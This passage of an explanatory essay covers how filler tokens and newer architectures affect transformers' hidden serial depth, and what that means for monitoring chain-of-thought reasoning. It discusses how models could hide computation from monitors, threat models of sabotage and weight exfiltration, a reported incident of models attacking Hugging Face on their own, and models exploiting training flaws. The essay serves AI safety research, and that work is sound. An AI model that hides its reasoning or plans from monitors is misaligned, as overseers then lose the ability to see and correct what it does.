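| B | G | D | E | not needed |
| D | I | E | not needed | not needed |

In the third round, A reads the slip at B, which by then names the box four hops further on. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of hops, so 1,024 hops take ten rounds.

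Attention suits this method well because in each round, positions read what other positions have stored. In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a version in which every hop leads back to an earlier place in the text. In the string baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop leads to b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops lead to c.

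"Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth" proves that a transformer can follow k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down) and one attention head per layer. Small transformers trained on strings of 100 letters matched the formula. Those with four layers did well on up to 4 hops, those with five on up to 8, and those with six on up to 16. Their attention patterns resembled the method from the proof. By the same formula, 21 layers are enough for a million hops. An 80-layer model could in principle follow any chain of this kind that fits in its input, if it learned the method.

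Sanford and colleagues didn't need filler tokens, because the positions of the input letters hold the partial results. Filler could help when the input positions can't do this, such as when an entry in a list points to a later one. The earlier entry's position can't attend to the later entry, but filler tokens placed after the list can attend to all of it.

The shortcut for the shuffle problem, combining shuffles in pairs, works in a similar way. Take eight shuffles of three cards and write 231 for the shuffle that moves the first card to second place, the second to third and the third to first:

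- Start: 231, 213, 312, 132, 321, 231, 213, 312
- Round 1: 132, 213, 132, 132
- Round 2: 231, 123
- Round 3: 231

In the first pair, 231 moves the first card to second place and 213 moves it back to first. The second card goes to third place and stays there. The third card goes to first place and then to second. Together the two shuffles act like 132.

Following one card through eight shuffles takes eight lookups in a row. Combining the shuffles in pairs takes seven combinations with three lookups each, or 21 in total, but only three rounds. Extra positions let the model do this additional work in parallel, so it needs less depth.

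The rule for remainders modulo 97 can be treated as a table with 97 entries. Combining the table with itself gives a table for two uses of the rule, and two more rounds give tables for four and eight. A table for 1,024 uses takes ten rounds and 970 lookups. The earlier limit of 80 uses for an 80-layer model applied only because the model had no such table. With a few hundred dots, it might be able to build one.

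### Repeated squaring

Some chains have no known shortcut. The standard example is repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by N, where N is the product of two large primes.

When N is small, there is a shortcut for repeated squaring. Starting from 3 with N = 77, eight squarings give the remainders 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and 25. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that the remainders of powers of 3 repeat every 60 exponents. Eight squarings give 3²⁵⁶, and 256 is 16 more than a multiple of 60, so the remainder is the same as for 3¹⁶, which takes only four squarings. But if N has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret, nobody knows an efficient way to find that period, and a table of all remainders would be impossibly large.

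Pairing doesn't help either, because two squarings combine into the rule x → x⁴, and calculating x⁴ still takes two multiplications in sequence. Filler could speed up each multiplication, as in the first table, but it couldn't help beyond that.

The claim that no shortcut exists is a conjecture. Unconditional proofs exist for other chains, but they barely restrict real models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a theorem that a transformer with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence if H × d × p is at most n^(2^(−4L)). Here H is the number of attention heads, d the size of the vectors each head handles, p the number of bits per number, and n the length of the prompt. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, this limit is about 1.06. H × d × p is far larger than that in any real model, so the theorem doesn't apply.

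### Whether models find these methods

A shortcut helps only if the model learns it during training. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling* with star graphs, in which several branches of equal length run out from a central node. The model receives the graph's connections and the last node of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch without writing any intermediate steps. Longer branches require more dependent steps, and more branches make the graph wider.

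With training on a single branch length and feedback only on the final answer, a small eight-layer transformer learned to handle three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which could only be shown solved examples, reached seven. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

The number of layers doesn't seem to have limited the models. Pointer doubling would cover eight steps in three rounds, and making the small transformer deeper didn't raise its limit. Language models trained on five-step problems could solve some with up to eight steps, yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard problems. Apparently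 the networks can carry out longer chains than they can discover from final answers alone. Similarly, Pfau and colleagues' networks could use dots but couldn't learn to use them from dots alone.

In other tests, depth did limit trained transformers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that when the input grew too large for their number of layers, their performance fell to the limit the paper proves for models without a chain of thought. Open-weight reasoning models also dropped back to baseline on the same problem without their chain of thought.

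### Questions that chain facts

Researchers call questions like the one about Obama's wife two-hop questions. Answering one takes only two dependent lookups, so a model with dozens of layers should have more than enough depth, but the lookups have to happen in the right order.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) traced the order in which models resolve the steps of questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The models identified John Lennon in early layers and only then began retrieving his spouse, sometimes in layers that no longer held the fact. Copying results back to earlier layers corrected up to 66% of failures. A question counted as corrected if at least one such copy produced the right answer, so a single fixed rule for what to copy might do worse.

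Filler tokens can't move a result back to an earlier layer, but they could help if they let the model find the first fact sooner. A model that identifies Michelle Obama at layer 25 instead of layer 60 can still use layer 30 to look up when she was born.

Models may not resolve hops neatly one after another. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) probed GPT-J and Llama 3 on questions with two to four hops and casts doubt on the idea that each hop has its own group of layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models found the linking entity but higher layers often didn't use it, so finding it early may not be enough.

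The largest effects of filler on such questions come from Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. One of his two-hop questions asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, and the 1937 winner was Roger Martin du Gard. A three-hop question asks for the motto of the state that was number 34 to join the union, but gives the 34 as the atomic number of selenium. The models had to answer immediately, with or without a count from 1 to 300:

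| Model | Two hops: without and with filler | Three hops: without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

Repeating the question worked about as well as filler. On a related task that required adding two facts, repeating the question five times raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt contained no solved examples. Older models did much worse on multi-hop questions. Even in its best format, GPT-4 answered only 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly.

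Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for it and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a slightly under 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning greatly inflated its scores.

A commenter on Long's post reported a conflicting result. In their tests on two-hop questions such as the one about Obama's wife, models did about as badly with dots as without, but much better when they could write down the intermediate answer. The commenter didn't give scores or name the models. If the models were older or weaker, the result would fit Greenblatt's finding that filler mostly helps the most capable models.

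The Obama question is also a poor test because his biography and his wife's birth date often appear in the same text, so a model may have learned the answer without connecting the two facts. To avoid this problem, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Greenblatt reduced it by linking unrelated facts. Always guessing the most common answer to his questions would score below 5%.

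Models have even more trouble combining facts they have only just learned. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

### Why a gain on hops doesn't show added depth

Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions without filler, so it evidently had enough layers for two hops on at least those questions. The rise to 60% with filler could come from faster lookups or from preparing several candidates at once.

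Four-hop questions are a better test of whether filler adds serial steps, and every model scored at or near chance on them. Gemini's score with filler fell from 60% on two-hop questions to 34% on three-hop questions. The same proportional drop would have left it at about 19% on four-hop questions. Its actual drop was sharper, which suggests that the model ran out of usable layers, although the four-hop questions also combine different kinds of facts.

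A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested two ways repeats could help on tasks that don't seem parallel. Repeats might make the task stand out more, or the model might make many unreliable attempts in parallel and take a kind of majority vote. Suppose each attempt is right 20% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time. In 100 attempts, the right answer would get about 20 votes and any wrong answer at most about 5. Attempts inside one network would share many mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. The vote would need no extra steps, but nobody has shown that models do this.

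Filler tokens can carry an intermediate result in a chain, though each such transfer still uses up a layer. In their equation problems, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one question to another that differed in one intermediate value. The first question's answer then rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking for the second question, though the model switched to that answer in only 6.4% of cases.

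Greenblatt's tests with tables suggest that performance depends heavily on how a model stores its facts. He gave Opus 4.5 a table in the prompt for each hop, so it could match names in the text instead of recalling facts from its weights. With repeats, it correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Attention can read a table in the text at any layer, while a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

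Smaller models struggle even when the facts are in the text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters read about 100 tokens on three people's birth years and had to follow one link before they looked up the year. After training on a trillion tokens, they scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Two lookups can hardly require more depth than such a network has, so it must have failed for some other reason.

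More depth doesn't guarantee success either. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a transformer that runs its layers twice. It answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose linking entity was missing from the two-hop training examples. They then fed that entity into the second run as a token embedding, the form in which early layers normally receive a word. Two of the three versions that did this became almost perfect when trained only on the answers.

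### An experiment that could tell width from depth

To separate the two explanations, we need problems that require the same total work but differ in the number of dependent steps. Greenblatt roughly did this by testing models both on following N hops and on adding up N separate facts, which they can look up in parallel. They were better at adding, though by less than he expected, and filler helped on both tasks. But the tasks used different questions, and adding has its own difficulties.

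A cleaner test could use a rule such as x → x² + c (mod 997), with a different c each time. Every problem would contain 24 uses of the rule in one of these arrangements:

| Separate chains | Uses of the rule in each chain |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 24 |

At the end, the model would add the results. If there were fewer than 24 chains, the problem would supply extra numbers so that the model always had 24 to add. The experimenters would need a rule that the model can reliably apply once, but whose table is too large to build using a few hundred dots. Otherwise the model could combine steps in pairs, as with the remainders modulo 97.

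They would then run every arrangement with 0, 10, 30, 100 and 300 dots after the question. A row of dots before the question would test whether the filler works only as a cue, and a written chain of thought would show the effect of real extra steps.

If dots add only width, they should help most with the many short chains. The longest chain the model can finish might also grow at first, since each step could take fewer layers, but it should stop growing once each step takes as few layers as possible. If each dot added a step, the longest chain would keep growing with more dots. Testing only no dots and 300 dots couldn't distinguish these explanations, because both allow an initial gain.

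## How hidden serial depth is measured, and which architectures raise it

In a standard transformer, a row of filler dots adds no layers. Some newer designs carry activations back to earlier layers, or from one position to the next within a layer, and in some of these a dot can add a serial step. Comparing these designs requires a measure of depth that doesn't depend on how each designer defines a layer.

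### Why layers are a poor unit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that counting each layer as one step depends a lot on judgement. Engineers may treat normalisation as a separate layer or as part of its neighbour, and an attention layer performs more sequential operations than a single matrix multiplication.

Serial depth can be measured as circuit depth, using circuits that carry numbers rather than bits. One gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function such as a square root to a single number. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so it doesn't depend on how the code is written. The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because a giant lookup table would otherwise make any function shallow.

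Hidden depth, or opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest path between two values that people can read without passing through another readable value. Readable values include the tokens in the prompt and the tokens the model writes. When a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning, the full chain of computation can run through all 300 forward passes, but the opaque serial depth is that of one pass.

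### Calculating an upper bound

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work backwards from each readable value, stopping when they reach another. The depth at any point is the number of steps its operation takes plus the largest depth among its inputs. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

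Their smallest example is a network that takes in one number, has two hidden layers of four units each, and puts out one number:

- The first hidden layer does a multiplication and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second does a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function, which takes 4.
- The output does a multiplication and two rounds of addition, which takes 3.

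The total is 9 steps. They did the same by hand for Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model with 26 layers. In 22 of those layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens. In the other four, it covers all T tokens of the text.

| Part of the network | Steps |
|---|---|
| Looking up the embedding | 19 |
| 22 layers with short-range attention | 22 × 169 = 3,718 |
| 4 layers with full attention | 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) = 604 + 8 log₂ T |
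| Final normalisation and unembedding | 17 + 12 = 29 |
| Total | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T |

At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490 steps, or about 170 per layer.

A calculation like this can take hours, so they published a program that does it in seconds from the model's code. The program misses some shortcuts, and its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones calculated by hand (5,728 for Gemma 3 1B). They used it to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a bound of 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. But the example had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it at 512 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Gemma.

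Later figures show the opposite. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used the same program on the Gemma 4 family and got 21,235 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary model with 31 billion. These are all upper bounds, so some of the differences may come from how engineers wrote the code.

### Does filler add depth after all?

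The formula for Gemma contains log₂ T, so a longer text has a higher bound. A forum commenter had raised this as an objection to the claim that filler can't make a model's reasoning serially deeper. The commenter also argued that because signals can't travel faster than light, a larger computation has to happen in separate places, and combining the results takes time.

Filler does raise the bound on serial depth, but only slightly. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the bound for Gemma 3 1B from about 4,450 to 4,458. Each doubling adds eight steps because each of the four full-attention layers sums over the whole text twice, and each sum gets one step longer. A single written token lets the model start another pass, which can add about 4,450 steps to the full chain. Filler would have to double the length of the text about 556 times to add that many.

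The eight steps aren't much use for reasoning either. They are all additions that attention needs to total its weights and average the values, so the model can't use them to do another lookup or apply x → x² + 1 again.

The logarithmic growth in depth also depends on the choice of gates. If majority gates replace two-input gates, the depth stays constant however long the text is.

### Redwood Research's version

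Redwood Research put its own version of the measure on its blog on 10 September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues published it as a paper in November. They call it NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they give this approximation, where the brackets mean rounding up:

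- NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

An 80-layer model with vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 1,000 tokens has an NLS depth of about 80 × (52 + 10 + 17) = 6,320. Doubling the length of the text adds one step per layer, which raises the depth to 6,400.

These gates can do more in one step, so the depth figures are lower. For Gemma 3 1B at full length, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490. A depth figure therefore means little unless we know the method used to calculate it. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, calculating both the same way.

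The two groups also differ on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a value, or considering what training optimised that value for. Sheffield and colleagues rely on the architecture and training alone. Tokens count as readable on three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce them by imitating text, code or other material that people understand.
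- It can't output anything beyond those tokens, apart from a few with a fixed meaning, such as an end marker.
- Nobody has since modified it to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, such as encoded activations.

They add that training must not pass gradients back through the tokens the way it does through a network's layers. A company can check all this before training a model, so the measure can help it decide what to build.

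The drawback of NLS depth is that it doesn't measure whether the text is legible. A model's NLS depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns its reasoning into gibberish, or if the model learns to hide intermediate results in a mixture of dots and commas, since both symbols come from ordinary text. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will be. They also worry that a legibility requirement would push companies to train the reasoning to look clean, which could make it less honest. A low NLS depth therefore means that long computations have to pass through tokens, but people may not be able to understand those tokens.

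The measured depth can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a small normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run takes 100 steps, which adds 12,200 steps in total. Each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't do any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this overcount a flaw in their definition.

With those caveats, hidden depth has grown slowly in open-weight models. It rises with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth is projected to grow about 22% a year. No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000.

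### Designs that carry activations further

Changing the architecture can raise hidden depth much faster. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of the vectors. The growth rates for the standard transformer, nonlinear recurrence and latent chain of thought come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the others follow from Sheffield and colleagues' descriptions.

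| Design | Hidden depth grows like | What one more position adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | Almost nothing |
| Recurrent blocks with a linear update | At most about L × log T × log D | Almost nothing |
| Recurrent blocks with a nonlinear update | (L + T) × log D | One update |
| Layers looped k times | k × L × (log T + log D) | Almost nothing |
| Looped layers with shared keys and values | T | Several loops |
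| Continuous latent chain of thought | L × latent steps × (log T + log D) | A full pass |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | L × T × (log T + log D) | A full pass |

### Recurrent blocks

A recurrent block keeps a running state and updates it at each position, from left to right. The update at one dot uses the state from the previous dot in the same layer, so the premise that a layer uses only the output of the layer below no longer holds. The longest path can go up L layers and across T positions, so filler can add serial depth. With 80 layers and a 100-token question, the path can be up to 180 steps long, and adding 300 dots raises that limit to 480.

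But that is only true if the network has to compute the states one after another. In many recurrent designs the update is linear: the new state is the old state times one quantity plus another, and neither quantity depends on the state. Two updates of this kind combine into a single update of the same kind. Take four of them:

- h → 2h + 1 followed by h → 3h + 4 gives h → 6h + 7.
- h → h + 5 followed by h → 2h gives h → 2h + 10.
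- The two results together give h → 12h + 24.

Starting from 0, applying the four updates one at a time gives 1, 7, 12 and 24. Combining them in pairs gives the same 24 in two rounds. As with the shuffles, 1,024 updates take ten rounds. A nonlinear rule such as x → x² + 1 usually has no such shortcut. Applying it twice gives x⁴ + 2x² + 2, and each further use doubles the highest power.

Mamba, a recurrent model, has a linear update. Software usually runs it one token at a time, but a mathematically equivalent parallel method exists, so Sheffield and colleagues count it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. DeltaNets also have linear updates, but they multiply the state by a matrix. Combining two updates therefore requires multiplying two matrices, which takes several steps, so DeltaNets add somewhat more depth than Mamba.

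The open-weight model Kimi-K3 uses a related design called Kimi Delta Attention and has a much higher NLS depth per layer than standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth gained by stacking more layers. Kimi Delta Attention's updates are linear, so the depth doesn't grow by a step with each filler token.

### Latent reasoning and full-bandwidth transformers

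A model with a continuous latent chain of thought feeds the final-layer vector at one position into the first layer at the next, instead of sampling a token at each step. The standard example is COCONUT, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024. If nobody can read the vectors, 1,000 latent steps have 1,000 times the hidden depth of a single pass.

Researchers disagree about some intermediate cases, such as token superpositions, in which the model feeds back a blend of several tokens' embeddings, weighted by how likely each token is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would call this blend readable because it consists of ordinary tokens and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never saw such blends in pretraining. For a chain of 1,000 steps, their measurements of hidden serial depth would differ by a factor of about 1,000.

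The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, can write ordinary tokens and pass activations forward at the same time. Sheffield and colleagues describe it as able to build on hidden state throughout an entire text. Its hidden serial depth is high even when its tokens are readable, because the activations carry computation forward without passing through the tokens.

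Filler tokens can add serial depth if each column passes its final activations to the bottom of the next. A model could then run as many layers in sequence over 300 dots as over 300 tokens of written reasoning, but someone checking the model would see only the dots.

Memory can have a similar effect over longer periods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound on hidden depth in terms of layers and tokens for a model that stores activations after one conversation and builds on them in the next, because each stored item can build on earlier ones.

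### Looped layers and shared keys and values

A looped transformer that runs its 60 layers twice before producing each token has the same depth as a standard transformer with 120 layers. If each loop keeps its own keys and values, the model works like a deeper standard transformer, and filler tokens still add only width.

The main worry is that loops are easier to add than layers. Huginn, a 2025 research model from Geiping and colleagues, could run up to 64 loops when answering. A company could train a model with few loops and let it run more later.

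Geiping and colleagues also describe a way to save memory by letting later loops overwrite the keys and values of earlier ones. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five sets of keys and values. Loop 6 then overwrites the set from loop 1. At the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 produced at the previous token, and the model can build on that for five more loops before passing the result to the token after. Each token adds about five loops to the serial chain, so 300 dots could add about 1,500, even though each token gets only ten. Sheffield and colleagues also conclude that the depth of this variant grows linearly with the number of tokens.

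So capping the number of loops per token doesn't necessarily cap the hidden depth of the whole text. But the architecture only makes these long chains possible, and a model would still have to learn to use them.

### DiffusionGemma and the question of what is readable

DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model based on Gemma 4, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Each revision passes the current draft and one vector for each position to the next.

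Engels and colleagues calculated the model's opaque serial depth in two ways. If nobody can read the vectors, the whole series of revisions counts as one hidden computation with a bound of 608,016 steps, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the vectors are readable, only the computation between revisions counts, and the bound falls to 23,571 steps, 1.1 times the Gemma 4 model's. The larger figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which reduces that depth to about a third.

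Some evidence supports the lower figure. Each vector starts as a weighted blend of token embeddings, and Engels and colleagues limited this blend to the eight most likely tokens, or to those with a probability above 3%, without hurting performance on coding, maths and science tests. Most of the tokens above 3% were the final word at that position, a similar word, or a word that ended up nearby. Many of the top eight were harder to interpret because, Engels and colleagues explain, the model is often nearly certain of its first choice late in the process, so the other seven are fairly arbitrary.

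Even if we can read every draft, we may not understand why the model changed one into the next. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on how DiffusionGemma was built, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make a future model's vectors harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still count the model as having high NLS depth. They doubt that methods for reading activations can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expect these methods to work less well on larger models.

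### What OpenAI has said about Astra

In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, says that Astra "reportedly" uses recurrent depth and that OpenAI had said its ability to monitor the model was reduced. The reports of looping are unconfirmed, and Sheffield and colleagues say only that Astra may be a looped transformer.

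Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* discusses whether this looping is the "neuralese recurrence" that people had warned about, in which a model thinks in vectors that nobody can read. The answer depends on the kind of loop. Running the layers three times before each token triples the hidden depth, while carrying the vectors from token to token can multiply it by thousands.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to these concerns on X in early September. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's "present frontier models, including Astra" is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Redwood Research quoted the sentence in its blog post a few days later, and his statement is now the main public evidence on Astra's depth.

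In his statement, Pachocki doesn't specify whether he counted depth for one token or for the whole text. If he meant the longest hidden path through a whole text, the statement rules out anything like a long latent chain of thought. If he meant depth for one token, a looped model with shared keys and values could stay within a factor of two per token and still build long hidden chains across many tokens. He also doesn't say whether OpenAI could increase the number of loops later.

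GPT-4 is also an awkward reference point because OpenAI hasn't published its depth. Sheffield and colleagues think the best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If one of them had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is three times as deep as that model. With depth growing by a factor of 1.22 a year, open-weight models would take more than five years to deepen that much.

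One forum user tried to test Astra's depth from the outside by giving models long chains of simple calculations to complete without writing down any intermediate steps. Astra completed chains about four times as long as the next-best OpenAI model could. On some tasks, it predicted the result without doing every step. With operations chosen to prevent this, its chains were still about three times as long.

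A deeper network would explain this, but so would better use of the same layers. Models often fail at chains much shorter than their layers allow, so training alone could greatly improve results. We can't tell from the test how much of Astra's lead comes from its architecture.

Pachocki's statement also covers only the models OpenAI had in September. By late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. To make claims like Pachocki's easier to check, Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies give outside experts the unredacted results of their experiments on architecture and monitorability, and let those experts run their own tests and publish their findings.

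## What this implies for long hidden plans

People have drawn opposite conclusions about safety from the experiments with dots. Pfau and colleagues wrote that their results raise concerns about "unauditable, hidden computations" that drift away from the text a model writes. Long took the same results as evidence against long-term secret reasoning.

Pfau and colleagues and Long agree about what the network can do. With 14 inputs, the dots can hold 91 sums that appear nowhere in the text, but this hidden computation takes only three layers. Pfau and colleagues worry that it is hidden because companies mostly align models by judging their outputs. Human feedback, for example, rewards or penalises the tokens a model produces, and raters can't tell from a row of dots what the model computed. Long cared more about whether a model could use the dots to carry a line of reasoning forward, which it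 can't do.

Dots are easy to spot, but Pfau and colleagues point out that other text can also provide extra width if it takes little computation and comes before something harder. A polite opening paragraph could add as much width as a row of dots without looking suspicious. It seems safest to assume that models have hidden width almost everywhere. The limit on depth is then the main reason to doubt that they can work out long plans in secret.

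### The reassuring argument

The argument from limited depth to limited hidden planning has three premises:

1. A dangerous plan takes more dependent steps than a model can do in one forward pass.
2. Longer chains have to pass through tokens that the model writes.
3. People, or other models working for them, can read those tokens and recognise the plan.

The usual form of the argument comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They expect many of the worst harms, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, to require sophisticated planning. Planning needs working memory to store intermediate results and build on them. A transformer has to use its chain of thought as that memory for any long enough sequence of serial steps.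 They conclude that transformers must reason in their chain of thought on hard enough tasks, and that people can understand this reasoning by default.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a tendency to think out loud. Models often write down reasoning that they could have done silently, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. The necessity and the tendency both help a monitor, an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious behaviour. But as long as the architecture stays the same, the depth limit remains even if the model loses its tendency to think out loud.

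Reading the chain of thought has already helped in one serious incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who noted that the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. So the models did reason in text, though they may not have needed to.

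### Why some plans may need many steps

Many planning problems fit a mathematical model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the planner is in some state and picks an action. The next state depends partly on that action and partly on chance. Actions bring rewards, and the goal is to get the highest total reward on average.

Suppose a traveller moves between towns for 128 days. Each morning she picks a road, and the weather partly decides which town she reaches. The standard method starts from the last day and works backwards:

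- value of a town today = the best, over all roads, of the road's reward plus the average value of the towns it may lead to tomorrow

Today's values depend on tomorrow's, so this takes 128 rounds, one after another.

If the weather never mattered, she could use pointer doubling. She would make a table of the best two-day trips between all pairs of towns, join those into four-day trips, and keep doubling to reach 128 days in seven rounds.

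The shortcut no longer works when a road's destination is random, because she can't plan the first half of the trip without knowing what the second half is worth. Suppose one road always leads to town A and another leads to A or B with equal probability. If A is worth 4 points and B is worth 10, the second road is better because it is worth 7 on average. If B is worth 0, the second road is worth only 2 on average, so the first is better. She could prepare a plan for every possible set of values, but the number of cases would soon become enormous.

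Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best plan is P-complete when chance is involved, but that a parallel algorithm can find it very quickly otherwise. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) write in *Limits to Parallel Computation* that P-complete problems "all appear to lack highly parallel solutions". Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the 1987 result to suggest that it would be hard for a network of limited depth to do much planning in a single forward pass.

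This supports the first premise, but less strongly than it may seem. The theorem is about finding the best possible plan for problems of any size, while a harmful plan only has to be good enough and may involve few decisions. If each decision took eight layers, ten decisions would fit into an 80-layer model.

### How much fits into one forward pass

Long acknowledged that a model with over 100 layers can do a fair amount of hidden sequential work. To measure how much, researchers make the model answer without a chain of thought and find its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

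The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on competition maths, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes, so the horizon doubled slightly more than three times. UK AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score.

A second estimate covers more than maths. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post based on 37 tasks, puts the horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solves almost all of the tasks. In an earlier study, *Think Fast*, the same group used data up to April 2026 to predict horizons above 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the new estimate is right, Astra reached about 30 minutes more than three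 years early.

Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as following several lookups in a row. That matters more for hidden planning than a gain in recall would. But a commenter on the post thought that Astra's skills without a chain of thought were unusually lopsided, so its results in maths and puzzles may be weak evidence of how well it could plan.

A 30-minute horizon doesn't mean a model can think in secret for 30 minutes. People spend much of that time writing things down and following dead ends, while a model may recall a similar problem or try several approaches in parallel. The human times can also be rough; in Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 guessed them. The 50% success rate at this horizon is low for a plan that must stay secret. If a plan depended on six independent judgements of this difficulty, all six would be right about 1.6%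 of the time.

Filler tokens add fairly little room for hidden planning. On Greenblatt's maths problems, they lengthened the horizon of the strongest models by a factor of about 1.3, while the horizon grew by a factor of more than eight from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) mentions evidence that models plan some of their reasoning internally before the chain of thought appears. The text may then present a decision that the model has already made. The limit on serial depth still applies to such a plan, because the model had to form it without any written steps.

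Anyone who relies on the depth limit therefore needs to know what a model can do in one forward pass. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) would require developers making such a case to establish that their models can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. That is harder to show for a model with a horizon of half an hour than for one with a horizon of three or four minutes.

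### Plans that take little working out

Some plans never need a long chain of hidden steps, however few layers the model has.

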